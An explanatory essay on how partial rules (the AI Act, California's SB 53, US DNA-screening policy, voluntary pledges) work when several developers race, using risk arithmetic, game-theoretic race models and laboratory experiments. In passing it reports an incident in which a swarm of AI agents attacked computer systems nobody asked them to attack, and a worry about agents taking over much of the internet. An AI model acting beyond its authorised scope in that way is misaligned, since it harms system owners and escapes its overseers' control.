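# How well partial regulation works when many actors develop a technology in parallel

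## What a partial rule is and how it can succeed or fail

A partial rule binds some developers of a technology and leaves others free. Most rules on new technologies are partial, because no legislature governs the whole world and few treaties include every state. The developers a rule applies to are the bound developers, and the rest are the unbound developers. Either group can include firms, universities, government laboratories and whole states.

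The distinction matters little while one developer is years ahead of everyone else, because a rule on that developer is in practice a rule on the technology. It matters much more when several developers are close to the same result. The danger may then come from a developer the rule doesn't cover, and those it does cover may lose their lead (the time by which one developer is ahead of the next). The pressure is worst in a development race, a contest in which being first brings a large reward and developers can move faster by taking less care.

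### How rules come to be partial

The most familiar boundary is territorial, though it need not follow the developer's nationality. According to the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), the AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, applies to any company that places a general-purpose model on the Union's market, wherever the company is based. The Act therefore covers a Californian firm that sells its model in Paris, but not a firm that builds the same model and keeps it out of Europe.

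A rule attached to funding binds only those who take the money, so two laboratories on the same street can face different requirements. On 5 November 2026 the White House issued a policy of this kind on synthetic DNA, made-to-order genetic material that biologists use in experiments and that a malicious buyer might use to build a pathogen. *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological risks, sets out the terms. Anyone who takes federal money for life-science research must buy synthetic DNA, and the benchtop machines that make it, only from certified suppliers. Those suppliers must verify their customers and screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides, the letters of the genetic code. A researcher who breaks the rules can lose the grant and be barred from federal funding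 for up to five years. None of this applies to a laboratory that runs on private money. 王方 (2026), in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, also reported the biosecurity specialist Gigi Gronvall's objections that the policy has force only inside the United States and covers only newly made machines.

Size thresholds leave small developers out on purpose. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most advanced AI models, covers developers who have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, or have started to. According to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), the law adds further duties for those with annual revenues above $500 million. Guidelines from the European Commission (2025) give a threshold ten times lower, 10^25 operations, for presuming that a model carries "systemic risk". A model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations would therefore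 fall under the stricter European duties but not the Californian law. Such thresholds also become outdated as developers learn to get the same ability out of less computing. California's Department of Technology has to recommend each year whether to update the law's definitions.

Treaties bind only the states that choose to join, and those with the most to lose from the rule are the most likely to stay out. Voluntary pledges probably have the same bias in a stronger form. In September 2026, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, unilaterally committed the company to giving outside evaluators the kind of access employees have (Amodei 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier*). A developer willing to bind itself is probably among the more careful already, so its pledge will remove less risk than the same terms would if a law imposed them on a careless rival.

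### What can follow

Rule-makers hope that a partial rule will make the actors it covers more careful. *Modeling the effects of routine screening for accidental lab-acquired infections* (Cohen, Ren and colleagues, 2026) estimates how much one precaution can help. It simulates a laboratory with 20 workers, in contact with 980 people outside it, after one worker has caught a virus resembling the original strain behind Covid-19. Without routine testing, the infection grew into an outbreak of 50 or more cases 42% of the time. Weekly tests reduced that to 30% under pessimistic assumptions and 20% under optimistic ones, and testing five times a week reduced it to 19% and 12%. High-security laboratories do not normally test workers who have no symptoms, so a rule requiring such tests would add a precaution that is now missing.

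Care often takes time, so developers bound by a rule may slow down even if the rule-makers didn't intend it. In November 2026 Anthropic put off the main training run of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. Amodei called this "very substantial" in a race where leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) put the resulting delay to dangerous capabilities at a median of two to three days, though he suspected that the model's estimate was slightly low. Both can be right, because six weeks may be a large sacrifice for one company but a trivial delay for the world, particularly when the company's research continues in the meantime. Anthropic had argued in June that a pause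 by a single laboratory would change who leads without producing the wider deliberation it thought necessary (Quartz, 2026). Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes a similar worry between countries, that a unilateral American slowdown would cede the frontier to China. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) disputes the premise that safety oversight slows development so much.

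Actors not bound by a rule may respond by doing more of what it restricts. Leakage, a term from climate policy, is the share of the bound actors' reduction that this increase cancels. If one country's steelmakers cut their emissions by 100 tonnes, and foreign steelmakers pick up the lost orders and emit 30 tonnes more, leakage is 30%. *Carbon Leakage under Incomplete Environmental Regulation* gives an illustrative estimate of 25–30% "or (much) higher" for European steel. Leakage above 100% means the rule has made matters worse. This can happen when exempt producers emit more per tonne of steel than the ones they replace, a possibility that Microeconomic Insights' *Can market based regulation reduce greenhouse gas emissions?* allows for.

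Development of a new technology can leak the way steel production does, with customers, staff and investors moving to developers the rule doesn't bind. It can also leak without any of them moving, because an unbound developer who sees bound rivals slow down may decide it can now win and cut corners to do so.

Actors that a rule does not bind may also copy it. A DNA supplier that serves both federal grantees and private customers may find it simplest to screen everybody. Hopkins (2026) suggests in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* that screening could spread worldwide without a treaty if foreign suppliers must screen to sell in the American market. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei describes a softer mechanism called "Race to the Top". Recruits who choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice tell the companies they turned down, and those companies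 then take an interest in the practice. The evidence is Amodei's own experience of recruiting, and the essay does not quantify the effect. In each case, the unbound party wants something the bound side has, such as a market or a pool of talent. Without such an incentive, copying is hard to expect. NTI points out that suppliers that sell only to private customers have little reason to pay for screening.

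### Local and shared harm

How much the actors that a partial rule doesn't cover matter depends on where the harm occurs. Local harm occurs mainly within the regulating country, while shared harm affects everyone, regardless of who causes it.

A country that tightens its rules on clinical trials makes patients there safer from the day the rules take effect, even if trials abroad are laxer. It has to weigh this benefit against the drawbacks, which may include losing some research to its neighbours, but it doesn't need other countries to cooperate to get the benefit. A kind of leakage can even help it, as when a factory moves abroad to escape a law on smoke and no longer emits smoke at home.

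The consequences of an escaped pandemic virus, by contrast, "would be shared by all of us", as Klotz and Sylvester (2014) put it in *The Consequences of a Lab Escape of a Potential Pandemic Pathogen*. They were arguing for an international agreement with short-notice inspections, at a time when no international rules governed this research. *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* assumes that a quarter of the relevant research takes place in the United States. If so, and if the work is equally risky everywhere, a perfect American rule would leave three quarters of the accident risk in place. The regulating country would bear the whole burden of its rule but share the benefit with everyone, which gives each country a reason to let others go first. Any research that moved abroad to avoid the rule would also still threaten that country, since a virus that escapes from a relocated laboratory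 is just as dangerous.

A partial rule is therefore easier to justify when the harm is local, but it can still be useful against shared harm. Removing a quarter of the risk of a pandemic would be worth a lot, provided the remaining risk didn't grow. Many technologies can cause both kinds of harm. A chatbot that gives bad medical advice harms its users, whom a national law can protect, whereas the harm from a swarm of AI agents taking over much of the internet, a possibility that worries Amodei, wouldn't be confined to one country.

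### A worked example

The arithmetic of shared harm is simple enough to do in full. The figures here are illustrative and describe no real industry. Suppose that five developers each have a 2% chance per year of causing a disaster, and that whether one of them does so has no bearing on whether the others do. The chance that all five get through the year safely is 0.98 multiplied by itself five times, or 90.4%. The chance of at least one disaster is the remainder, 9.6%. For n developers with yearly risks p₁ to pₙ, the formula is:

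P = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)

Klotz and Sylvester used the same formula for laboratories working on dangerous influenza strains. They derived a 0.2% risk of escape per laboratory per year from four undetected or unreported infections in 2,044 laboratory-years. For ten laboratories over ten years, the risk of at least one escape is 18%.

Now let a rule cut the yearly risk from 2% to 0.2% for whichever developers it binds.

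| Case | Risk of each of the first four | Risk of the fifth | Chance of at least one disaster in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 2% | 2% | 9.6% |
| Rule binds four, the fifth carries on as before | 0.2% | 2% | 2.8% |
| Rule binds four, the fifth takes more risk | 0.2% | 6% | 6.7% |
| Rule binds all five | 0.2% | 0.2% | 1.0% |

Binding four of the five developers removes most of the risk. Nearly all of what remains comes from the fifth, so a stricter rule for the other four would barely reduce it. Even if those four became perfectly safe, the total risk would still be 2%. Extending the existing rule to the fifth developer reduces the risk more than perfecting it for the other four.

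If the fifth developer responds by tripling its risk to 6%, it undoes 58% of the reduction, but the world is still safer than with no rule. The rule makes things worse only if the fifth developer's risk rises above 1 − 0.98⁵/0.998⁴, or about 8.9%, which is more than four times its original 2%.

That margin depends heavily on the assumption that the rule cuts risk tenfold. In the simulation by Cohen and colleagues, weekly tests cut risk by 29% to 52%. If the rule only halves the risk of the four bound developers, to 1%, the break-even point drops to 5.9%, and the same 6% response leaves everyone slightly worse off than before.

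The formula can mislead more seriously when the risks are not independent. Suppose all five developers rely on the same method, and a hidden flaw in it causes an accident at all of them or none. Without a rule, the total risk is then 2%, the same as the risk at any one developer. Precautions at four developers leave it at 2%, because the flaw can still cause an accident at the fifth. If the fifth developer takes any extra risk in response to the rule, the total risk is higher than it would be with no rule. Real cases presumably lie between this and full independence. There is some sign of common causes in AI. After a swarm of agents in an OpenAI incident attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack, Amodei wrote that similar, less severe incidents had occurred across the industry, including at Anthropic.

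Adding up the developers' risks is also wrong if the harm depends only on who is first. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes AI development as increasingly a "winner-take-all" contest, and in an extreme version only the winner's carelessness would matter. The total risk is then the average of the five developers' risks, weighted by each one's chance of winning. If their chances are equal, the total risk is 2% before the rule and 0.56% after it, provided the fifth developer carries on as before. But if the fifth takes a 6% risk, the rule raises the total risk once that developer's chance of winning passes 31%, up from 20% at the start. A rule that greatly slows the bound developers could easily push it past that point.

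In real cases, nobody knows the formula's inputs well. *Gain-of-Function Research*, an ethical analysis of experiments that make pathogens more dangerous, compares two published estimates of the risk of starting a pandemic. One is a chance of between 0.01% and 0.1% per laboratory-year. The other, which allows for special precautions at one laboratory, is one pandemic every 33 billion years. Amodei objects to describing AI development as a throw of dice with a fixed chance of disaster, because the size of the risk depends on what developers choose to do. The objection is fair, and it means that the 2% can change and that the interesting question is what changes it. The formula can accommodate this, since a rule works by changing developers' choices.

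### Kinds of evidence

Researchers can use mathematical models of development races to work out what self-interested developers would do under a given rule. This can identify the conditions under which a partial rule backfires, but not whether those conditions hold in practice. In experiments, researchers put people or AI models into a simplified race and record their choices. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants responded to their opponent's previous move and leaned towards the unsafe option when they were behind. If real developers behave the same way, a rule that slows the developers it covers may tempt them to break it. It is unclear whether they do, since the participants were playing a game and had no laboratory at stake.

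Counts of simultaneous invention, where two or more parties independently make the same discovery at about the same time, are evidence of how long a technology would be delayed if its leading developer stopped. Studies of regulated industries measure actual leakage where real money was at stake, but steel and electricity producers are not racing to be first. The histories of nuclear weapons, genetic engineering and cryptography do include races, or something close to them, and show how parties not bound by the rules behaved over decades. However, there are few such histories, and each involves so many causes that it is hard to isolate the rule's effect. The conduct of AI developers since 2023 is the most direct evidence for AI, but it is also the shortest record, and much of it comes from companies describing their own behaviour.

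## Mathematical models of races in which only some competitors are bound

The formula for the chance of at least one disaster takes each developer's risk as given. Race models derive that risk from what developers want and know, so they can be used to calculate how an unbound rival would react if a rule bound one developer.

### The basic race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) sets out a model, extended by several later ones, in which teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and some maximum µ, with every value equally likely. Each team then chooses how much care to take, from 0 (none) to 1 (complete). Care slows a team down, so its score is its capability minus its care, and the highest score wins. The winner's care is also the probability that its AI works safely. The other teams' care doesn't affect that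 probability, because they never finish. A winner with a care of 0.7 succeeds 70% of the time and causes a disaster for everyone the other 30%.

A team values its own safe win at 1 and a disaster at 0. If a rival wins safely, the team gets 1 − e, where e is its enmity towards the rival. At e = 0 the team is indifferent to who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's safe win as bad as a disaster.

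The solution is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no team would gain by changing its own choice alone. Suppose first that no team knows anybody's capability, including its own. A team that trims its care by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/µ, and with care at s, each extra win is worth s × e more to it than the rival's win would have been. But with n teams it was going to win anyway with probability 1/n, and those wins are now riskier by ε. The gain and the loss balance when

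s = µ / (e × n)

or at complete care if the formula gives more than 1. With two teams, µ = 1 and full enmity, each takes a care of 0.5, and the race ends in disaster half the time. Halving the enmity brings both teams to complete care. Raising the number of teams to five lowers care to 0.2 and puts the risk at 80%, because a team in a crowded field has little chance of winning anyway and so has less to lose by cutting corners. A larger µ makes the race safer, since ability then counts for more and corner-cutting for less.

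The risk rises when teams know more about capabilities. If each team knows its own capability but not its rival's, the risk in the two-team race rises from 50% to 67%, because weak teams know they are weak and cut corners. The risk is also 67% if everyone's capability is public. The leading team then takes only as much care as its lead allows, since with any more the runner-up could overtake it by cutting corners. The teams' capabilities are random numbers between 0 and 1, which differ by a third on average, so the winner's care averages one third and the risk is two thirds.

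More teams generally mean more danger, but adding teams can reduce it when teams know only their own capability and ability matters a great deal. In that case only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is unlikely to beat many competitors. At an enmity of 0.5 and µ = 5, the formula in Armstrong and colleagues gives a risk of 3% with two teams and 1.3% with five.

### Binding one of two teams

The original model leaves every team free, but its assumptions also let us calculate the effect of a partial rule. In a simple case, there are two teams with µ = 1 and full enmity, and a rule holds one of them to complete care. The other team is free and knows about the rule. If neither team knows its own or the other's capability and the free team takes care s, the free team wins with probability 1 − s²/2. Its chance of a safe win is s × (1 − s²/2), which is highest at s = √(2/3), or about 0.82. The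 free team therefore chooses that level, wins two races in three, and causes a disaster in 18% of those wins, so the total risk of disaster is about 12%.

| What the teams know | Disaster without the rule | Disaster with one team bound | Bound team's chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50% | 12% | 33% |
| Their own capability | 67% | 17% | 25% |
| Both capabilities | 67% | 17% | 0% |
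| Nothing, and the free team never takes care | 93% | 100% | 0% |

In the first three cases the free team becomes more careful when its rival is bound, which is the opposite of leakage. Because the rule slows its rival, the free team is likely to win anyway, so it has more to lose from an accident. Most of the reduction in risk comes from this added care. If the free team had kept its care at 0.5, the rule would have lowered the risk only from 50% to 44%.

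The bound team may not object to being bound. When neither team knows its own capability or the other's, the bound team's chance of winning falls from 50% to 33%, but all its wins are now safe, so its chance of a safe win rises from 25% to 33%. When capabilities are public, the bound team does object, because the free team can see exactly how much caution it has to give up to win, and always wins.

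The 17% for public capabilities is an average over two cases. If the rule binds the team that is behind, the leader can take complete care and still win, so the risk is zero. If the rule binds the leader, the team behind cuts its care by just enough to make up the gap. Without the rule, a leader 0.2 ahead would choose a care level of 0.2, so binding it lowers the risk from 80% to 20%. A leader 0.6 ahead would choose a care level of 0.6, so binding it raises the risk from 40% to 60%. In this model, then, a rule that binds only a clear leader can raise the risk even when the rival responds sensibly.

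In the last row of the table, the rival takes no care, regardless of what the other team does. If unregulated, the other team would choose a care level of one third and win 22% of the time, and only one third of those wins would be safe. If it is bound to complete care, it can never win, and disaster is certain. The race can end well only if the other team wins safely. That team already chooses its care level to maximise the chance of a safe win, so any rule that changes its choice does harm. The rival might take no care because it is reckless or because it thinks the danger is imaginary.

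Binding one team still lowers the risk if the free team's care is fixed at a level above about 0.35. Below that level, the rule mainly makes the less careful team more likely to win.

### Luck, and the loser's share of the danger

Real races do not always go to the team with the highest score. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, added luck. If k₁ and k₂ are the scores of two states, the first wins with probability

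exp(m × k₁) / [exp(m × k₁) + exp(m × k₂)]

where m is the decisiveness of the race. At m = 0 the winner is a coin toss, and as m grows the race becomes the original one. They found that more decisive races are usually more dangerous, since a small advantage is then worth a large sacrifice of care.

Luck barely changes the effect of a partial rule. With two equally capable rivals, full enmity and m = 4, a team whose score is 0.5 higher has an 88% chance of winning. Each free team chooses a care level of 0.5, so the risk is again 50%. Binding one of them lowers it to 14%. If one team never takes care, binding the other raises the risk from 93% to 98%.

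Emery-Xu and colleagues also make a change that matters much more: they let the loser's care affect the outcome, as it would if a losing laboratory could still leak a pathogen. Without any rule, this makes the race more dangerous, because a state that takes care loses speed itself but shares the benefit with its rival. But it makes a partial rule look far better. Suppose the chance of safety is the average of the two teams' care, whoever wins. If one team never takes care, the second again chooses a care of one third, and the risk is 83%. Binding this second team to complete care lowers the risk to 50%. The reversal disappears because the bound team's precautions now count even when it loses.

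The pessimistic result about information is weaker when luck helps decide the race. When states learn how capable their rivals are, those that are far apart ease off, while those that are close take much less care. Emery-Xu and colleagues found that the first effect outweighs the second unless the race is highly decisive, so it is usually safer for capabilities to be public than private.

### Rivals that are behind

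A rule that slows the leader brings the laggard closer, and whether that is dangerous depends on how hostile the two are. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, models two states that learn about a risky technology over time. In each period, a state can wait, deploy a modest version it understands well, or deploy a more powerful version it understands less well.

If the two states are only moderately hostile, or the laggard is very weak, the laggard does not compete unless it catches up, so narrowing the gap is a bad idea. If they are bitter enemies, a capable laggard already cuts corners because that is its only chance of winning, and the shared risk falls if it catches up. A rule that slows the leader could therefore make a bitterly hostile rival more cautious but prompt a moderately hostile one to compete. The model does not determine which case applies to a given pair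 of states.

It also describes how safety research can backfire. When competitors are avoiding the riskiest versions of a technology, making those versions somewhat safer may lead them to deploy those versions after all. This risk compensation can cancel the safety improvement or even raise the overall risk. It is less of a problem between bitter enemies, who are more willing to deploy risky versions in the first place. The concern applies to any bound developer whose safety methods spread to unbound ones.

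### Slowing down alone

In the models so far, a rule binds some developers. Developers might also choose to slow down, and the theory of when doing so benefits them is useful for partial rules too, because a rule is much easier to pass and enforce if it doesn't leave the bound developers worse off.

In the original model, a disaster is never worse than losing to a hated rival. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) removes that limit. Two states each choose to race or to "pause", which means going slowly, since a state that pauses can still win. Winning by racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe, while winning after pausing carries none. The harm from a catastrophe is C times the value of a safe win.

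For evenly matched states in a winner-takes-all race with little technological uncertainty (σ = 0.1 in the paper's notation), the formulas give two thresholds for C. If the other state is pausing, a state does better by pausing too once C exceeds about 1.6. If the other state is racing, it does better by pausing only once C exceeds about 8.9. Between those values, each state would pause only if the other did.

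By contrast, a strong leader, one that would win 90% of the time if both behaved alike, gains by pausing alone once C reaches about 1. The laggard goes on racing until C reaches about 3.7. Between those values, the leader pauses and still wins about two thirds of the time, and the risk of catastrophe falls from 15% to 5%. This is much more encouraging than the earlier result about binding a clear leader, mainly because the laggard in this model can't take more than the standard 15% risk, whereas in the original model it could cut its care as far as it needed to.

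*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), a response to Amodei's call to pace AI development, models two firms that can change speed at any moment, from 0 (pausing) to 1 (racing), instead of choosing once between the two. Safety research advances at a fixed speed g, which is below 1. A disaster that would end both firms' profits is possible only when the more advanced firm's capability exceeds what safety research can handle, and the risk does not fall as that gap widens. The other firm's capability does not affect the risk. A firm's profits grow at rate α with its own capability and shrink at rate β with its rival's.

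Firms can race or they can pace, which means advancing along the safety line. Which of these is stable depends on the effective hazard, a single number for how dangerous racing from the line would be:

| Effective hazard | What self-interested firms can sustain |
|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Racing only |
| Between the two limits | Either racing or pacing |
| Above (1 − g)α | Pacing, and no longer unconditional racing |

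The lower limit, (1 − g)(α − β), is how much faster the firms' profits grow if both race rather than pace, so a hazard below it isn't enough to deter them from racing. The upper limit, (1 − g)α, is the profit growth a firm gives up if it slows down while its rival keeps racing. This loss is larger because the firm's own progress no longer offsets its rival's.

One of the paper's examples lies between the limits, with α = 2, β = 1, g = ½ and an effective hazard of 0.9. If the firms start level on the safety line, pacing together is worth 0.40 to each and racing together 0.345. If one firm instead starts with a small lead and slows to the pace of safety research while its rival races, the rival catches up after 0.2 units of time. If both then race, the leader gets 0.3396, compared with 0.3448 if it had raced from the start. The loss is only 1.5%, but a self-interested firm still wouldn't slow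 down. If the rival would start pacing once it caught up, the same slowdown would lead to a permanently safe path and leave the leader better off. Above the upper limit, a brief slowdown benefits the leader even if its rival never stops racing.

A rule that binds only the leader therefore creates a safe period whose length depends on the lead, and its lasting effect depends on what the follower does when that period ends. A rule that binds only the follower doesn't directly reduce the danger, because the follower doesn't determine it. Such a rule may even do harm because, as Fudenberg and Koh note, waiting becomes less attractive to the leader when the follower slows down.

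The paper also considers firms whose newest models stay hidden until deployment. A firm that secretly races during a lag of length L gains a lead of L × (1 − g) before its rival can react, so between the two limits pacing can survive only if the lag is short enough. The longest lag it can survive depends heavily on the hazard. With a constant hazard of 0.9 beyond the safety line and the other values as before, that lag is 0.61 units of time. With a hazard of 0.6, it is 0.09. The paper suggests shortening the lag by placing evaluators inside companies, such as staff of METR, an organisation that tests AI models.

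This is compatible with the finding that teams are safer when they know less, because the two concern different decisions. If each team chooses its level of care only once, learning that a rival is close can only change how much risk it takes. In an ongoing race, a firm can use the same information to respond to cheating, and expecting that response makes restraint worthwhile.

### Carelessness that spreads by imitation

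Other models don't assume that developers calculate their best strategy. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) uses evolutionary game theory, in which players tend to copy whoever has a higher payoff. Safe players give up a small amount of payoff and advance at speed 1. Unsafe players give up nothing and advance at a higher speed s, but they lose everything with probability p.

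In a short race, the final prize outweighs everything earned on the way. Two unsafe players reach it s times as fast as two safe ones but lose it with probability p, so the players as a group do better with safety when p is above 1 − 1/s. But an unsafe player also takes the whole prize from any safe one it meets, so safe conduct spreads by imitation only when p is above 1 − 1/(3s). When s is 1.5, the thresholds are 0.33 and 0.78. Han and colleagues see a need for regulation between them, where unsafe players displace safe ones although everyone would be better off if all were safe. Above 0.78, regulation is redundant. Below 0.33, they consider it excessive because it would hold back gains that are worth the risk.

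That last judgement depends on the model's definition of "welfare" as the average payoff of the players. By that measure, a 50% gain in speed outweighs a 30% chance of ruin. The short-race results hold if the racers share the losses from a setback, but the model leaves out harm to bystanders. For a technology whose accidents hurt outsiders, regulation would be excessive over a smaller range.

The number of players matters a great deal for partial rules. As it grows, regulation is needed under a wider range of conditions, until safety never prevails without it, because a large group is more likely to contain an unsafe player, and one is enough to win. In very long races, players may instead be more cautious than is good for them, because earnings along the way matter more than the prize and safe conduct spreads easily.

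The models above assume that any player may race any other. In *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings*, Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues (2020) instead placed players in networks where a few have many connections and most have few. They then made the best-connected players always act safely, which amounts to regulating only the most influential developers. In short races where safety was collectively better, this moved much of the remaining population towards safe conduct. In long races, fixing the behaviour of a single player in the best position, 0.1% of the population, was usually enough to make everyone act safely, even where more risk-taking would have been better.

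The result gives some support to rules that start with the largest firms. However, it depends on well-connected players collecting winnings from many races at once, which makes them look worth copying. Dividing each player's winnings by its number of connections largely removed the advantage of such networks. Presumably, few firms would copy a bound firm that was visibly losing money.

A rule can also bind only those who agree to it. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) models two players who may promise each other to act safely, with a penalty for breaking the promise. A player who declines may take risks without penalty, but committed players then stop acting safely towards it. Compared with punishing all risk-taking, this arrangement preserved risky innovation where the danger was low. It also produced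 more safety than punishment alone in the range where safety was needed. Committed players never have to be careful alone, whereas a statute that binds one country's firms still applies when their foreign competitors are unbound.

### Binding one link in a chain

Developers also build on each other's work as well as competing. Many AI products are made by a specialist that adapts another company's general-purpose model for a field such as medicine or law. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) examines what happens if a rule sets a minimum level of safety for the specialist alone.

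In the simplest version of the model, customers pay more for a safer product, the two companies share the revenue, and each company's costs rise with the square of the safety it adds. With the cost and revenue coefficients set to 1 and revenue split equally, the generalist and the specialist each add 0.25 without regulation, for a total of 0.5. Requiring the specialist to deliver a product with safety of at least 0.49 lowers the total to 0.49, even though the unregulated product already exceeds that minimum. The generalist can now add nothing, knowing that the specialist must supply all of the required safety or leave the market. The generalist's profit rises from 0.19 to 0.245, and the specialist's falls from 0.19 to almost nothing.

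The same formulas can also give drops much larger than 0.01. With an equal split of the revenue, any minimum between 0.375 and 0.5 backfires, and one just above 0.375 reduces the product's safety by a quarter. Laufer and colleagues proved that in this version of the model, some weak minimum backfires for every way of sharing the revenue except giving it all to one side. A minimum above the unregulated level can't backfire.

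Binding both companies works far better. If the generalist must reach 0.5 and the specialist must bring the product to 1, safety doubles, and with an equal split each company's profit rises from 0.19 to 0.25. Each company would have liked to invest more, provided that the other did too, but neither could trust the other to keep such a promise without a rule to enforce it. This may sometimes be why firms ask for regulation.

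### Which assumptions decide the outcome

In the basic race, a free developer takes more care when the rule binds its rival. It has no reason to rely on the rival's tests, since they don't make its own model safer. In the supply chain, a free generalist takes less care when the rule binds its customer, the specialist, because the specialist's tests protect the product they share and the generalist can leave the work to the specialist. The supply-chain pattern seems more likely where bound and free developers build on each other's work.

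The models also differ on whom to bind, because they differ on why leaders hurry. In the basic race, a leader cuts corners only because someone is close behind, so binding the follower is enough to make the leader careful. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the leader hurries because capability is profitable, so binding the follower changes little. Commercial AI developers plausibly have both motives. A government that binds only its own leading firms should therefore worry about the pressure they face from close followers, and one that hopes to hold back foreign followers should not count on its own leaders using the time to be careful.

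The effect of a partial rule depends most on whether the free team fears an accident. Suppose nobody in a race knows any team's capability, and a rule-maker can't tell whether the free team will respond as in the first row of the table above or ignore all danger as in the last. The rule removes 38 percentage points of risk in the first case and adds 7 in the second, so it is worth having unless the probability of the second is more than about 84%. This high threshold favours partial rules, but it arises partly because disaster was already nearly certain against a rival that takes no care, so the rule could add little risk. If the careful team were known to be 0.6 ahead of such a rival, it could have won with a care level of 0.6, and binding it would raise the risk from 40% to 100%. The case for a partial rule is therefore weakest where a careful team has a large lead that the rule would use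 up and its nearest rival does not believe in the danger.

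## Experiments in which people and AI models play development races

In a mathematical model, the modeller's assumptions determine how an unregulated developer reacts to a regulated rival. Experiments let researchers observe the reaction. However, no published race experiment appears to restrict only one of the players, so the evidence on partial regulation is indirect. It comes mostly from races between unrestricted players, some of whom happened to play safe or fall behind.

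### A race between two companies

Fernández Domingos and Han report the most relevant experiment in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, which builds on the evolutionary models of Han and colleagues. They recruited people online, paired them at random and told each to act for a company in a technological race. In every round, each player chose between Safe development, which moved them 1 step, and Unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps. Neither saw the other's choice until both had chosen.

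Choosing Unsafe also paid more immediately. If both players chose Safe, they earned 1 unit each, and if both chose Unsafe, they earned 2 each. If they chose differently, the Unsafe player earned 2.4 and the Safe player 0.6. Whoever was further along at the end won a much larger prize of 100 units, worth £2, which tied players split. The race lasted at least five rounds, and from the fifth onwards each round had a 20% chance of being the last, so players couldn't plan a final push for a known last round.

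Only a player who won or tied could have an accident, which wiped out everything that player had earned in the race. The chance of an accident was the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group. With a 60% maximum, a winner who had chosen Unsafe in half the rounds had a 30% chance of losing everything. An accident did not affect the opponent's earnings, so the game does not model shared harm.

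### Planned tests and later findings

Fernández Domingos and Han preregistered their main predictions and planned analysis, putting both on public record before collecting data so that they could not choose a hypothesis to fit the results. They expected that people would play Safe more often with a 90% maximum risk than with 60%, and that people's appetite for risk, measured beforehand with a choice of gambles, would predict how often they played Unsafe.

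Both predictions failed. Players chose Unsafe about 56% of the time in both groups, and their taste for gambling made no detectable difference. The researchers then added the group with a 10% maximum, in which players chose Unsafe 64% of the time. So people responded to danger, but only weakly. If developers respond similarly, making accidents worse for whoever causes them may achieve little once the consequences are already severe.

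The researchers found the results that gave the paper its title by looking for patterns after their planned tests had failed. Such exploratory results need to be confirmed with new data, because anyone who checks enough patterns will find some that look convincing by luck. The main analysis covers 338 people and 2,888 decisions, and one of its two headline results is more trustworthy than the other.

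The more solid finding is that players were more likely to choose Unsafe if their opponent had just done so. The odds were about 1.8 times as high, so a player who would otherwise choose Unsafe half the time would choose it 65% of the time. The result held in every version of the main analysis that included the opponent's move, and it matches what other researchers have found in repeated games of cooperation. It was weaker in the preregistered type of analysis, which lets each pair have its own general level of recklessness. In that analysis, the odds rose by only a third, and the result just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.057). Some of the larger figure probably reflects pairs settling into a shared habit rather than players responding to each other's latest move.

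The result about falling behind is much shakier. In the fullest version of the analysis, the effect of position depended on what both players had just done:

| Previous round | Change in the odds of playing Unsafe for each step further ahead |
|---|---|
| Both played Safe | 26% lower |
| Player Safe, opponent Unsafe | 7% lower |
| Player Unsafe, opponent Safe | 19% higher |
| Both played Unsafe | 23% higher |

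Only the figure in the first row supports the title. It was barely significant (p = 0.048), and it was no longer significant when the researchers left out players' first-round choices. In simpler versions of the analysis that averaged over all four situations, players who were ahead were, if anything, slightly more likely to play Unsafe, which may be because playing Unsafe is how they got ahead.

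The second row matters most for a partial rule because it describes a careful player whose rival has chosen Unsafe. Being one step further behind raised that player's odds of switching to Unsafe by about 8%, which is probably too little to distinguish from chance. Seeing the rival play Unsafe seems to have mattered far more than the size of the gap.

### Rushing or giving up

In that experiment the players' own choices determined who was behind, which makes cause and effect hard to separate. Kassab and Xie (2025), in *Dynamic Patent Races with Absorptive Capacity*, avoided this problem by assigning head starts. In the laboratory, 94 people played 470 races to accumulate 16 points of knowledge and win a prize. In each round a player could invest 0, 1 or 2 points, and higher investment cost more. Some pairs started level, while in others one player began 2 or 4 points ahead.

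Players who started ahead won about 95% of the time. Followers mostly eased off. In the longer races they invested an average of 0.84 points per round, compared with 1.47 for leaders and 1.65 for players who were level. These results show that people who fall behind may give up instead of rushing. Players had no choice to make about safety, so we can't tell whether followers would have cut corners.

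The two games gave players who fell behind different financial incentives. Kassab and Xie's players had to pay for their investments even if they lost, so a player who was behind saved money by quitting. In the AI race, only a winner could have an accident, and choosing Unsafe paid more in every round, so a player who was losing had no financial reason to be careful. A real developer that falls behind because of a rule will face both incentives to some degree. Computing power and salaries cost money whether or not the company wins, which favours dropping out, but skipping safety tests saves money and time.

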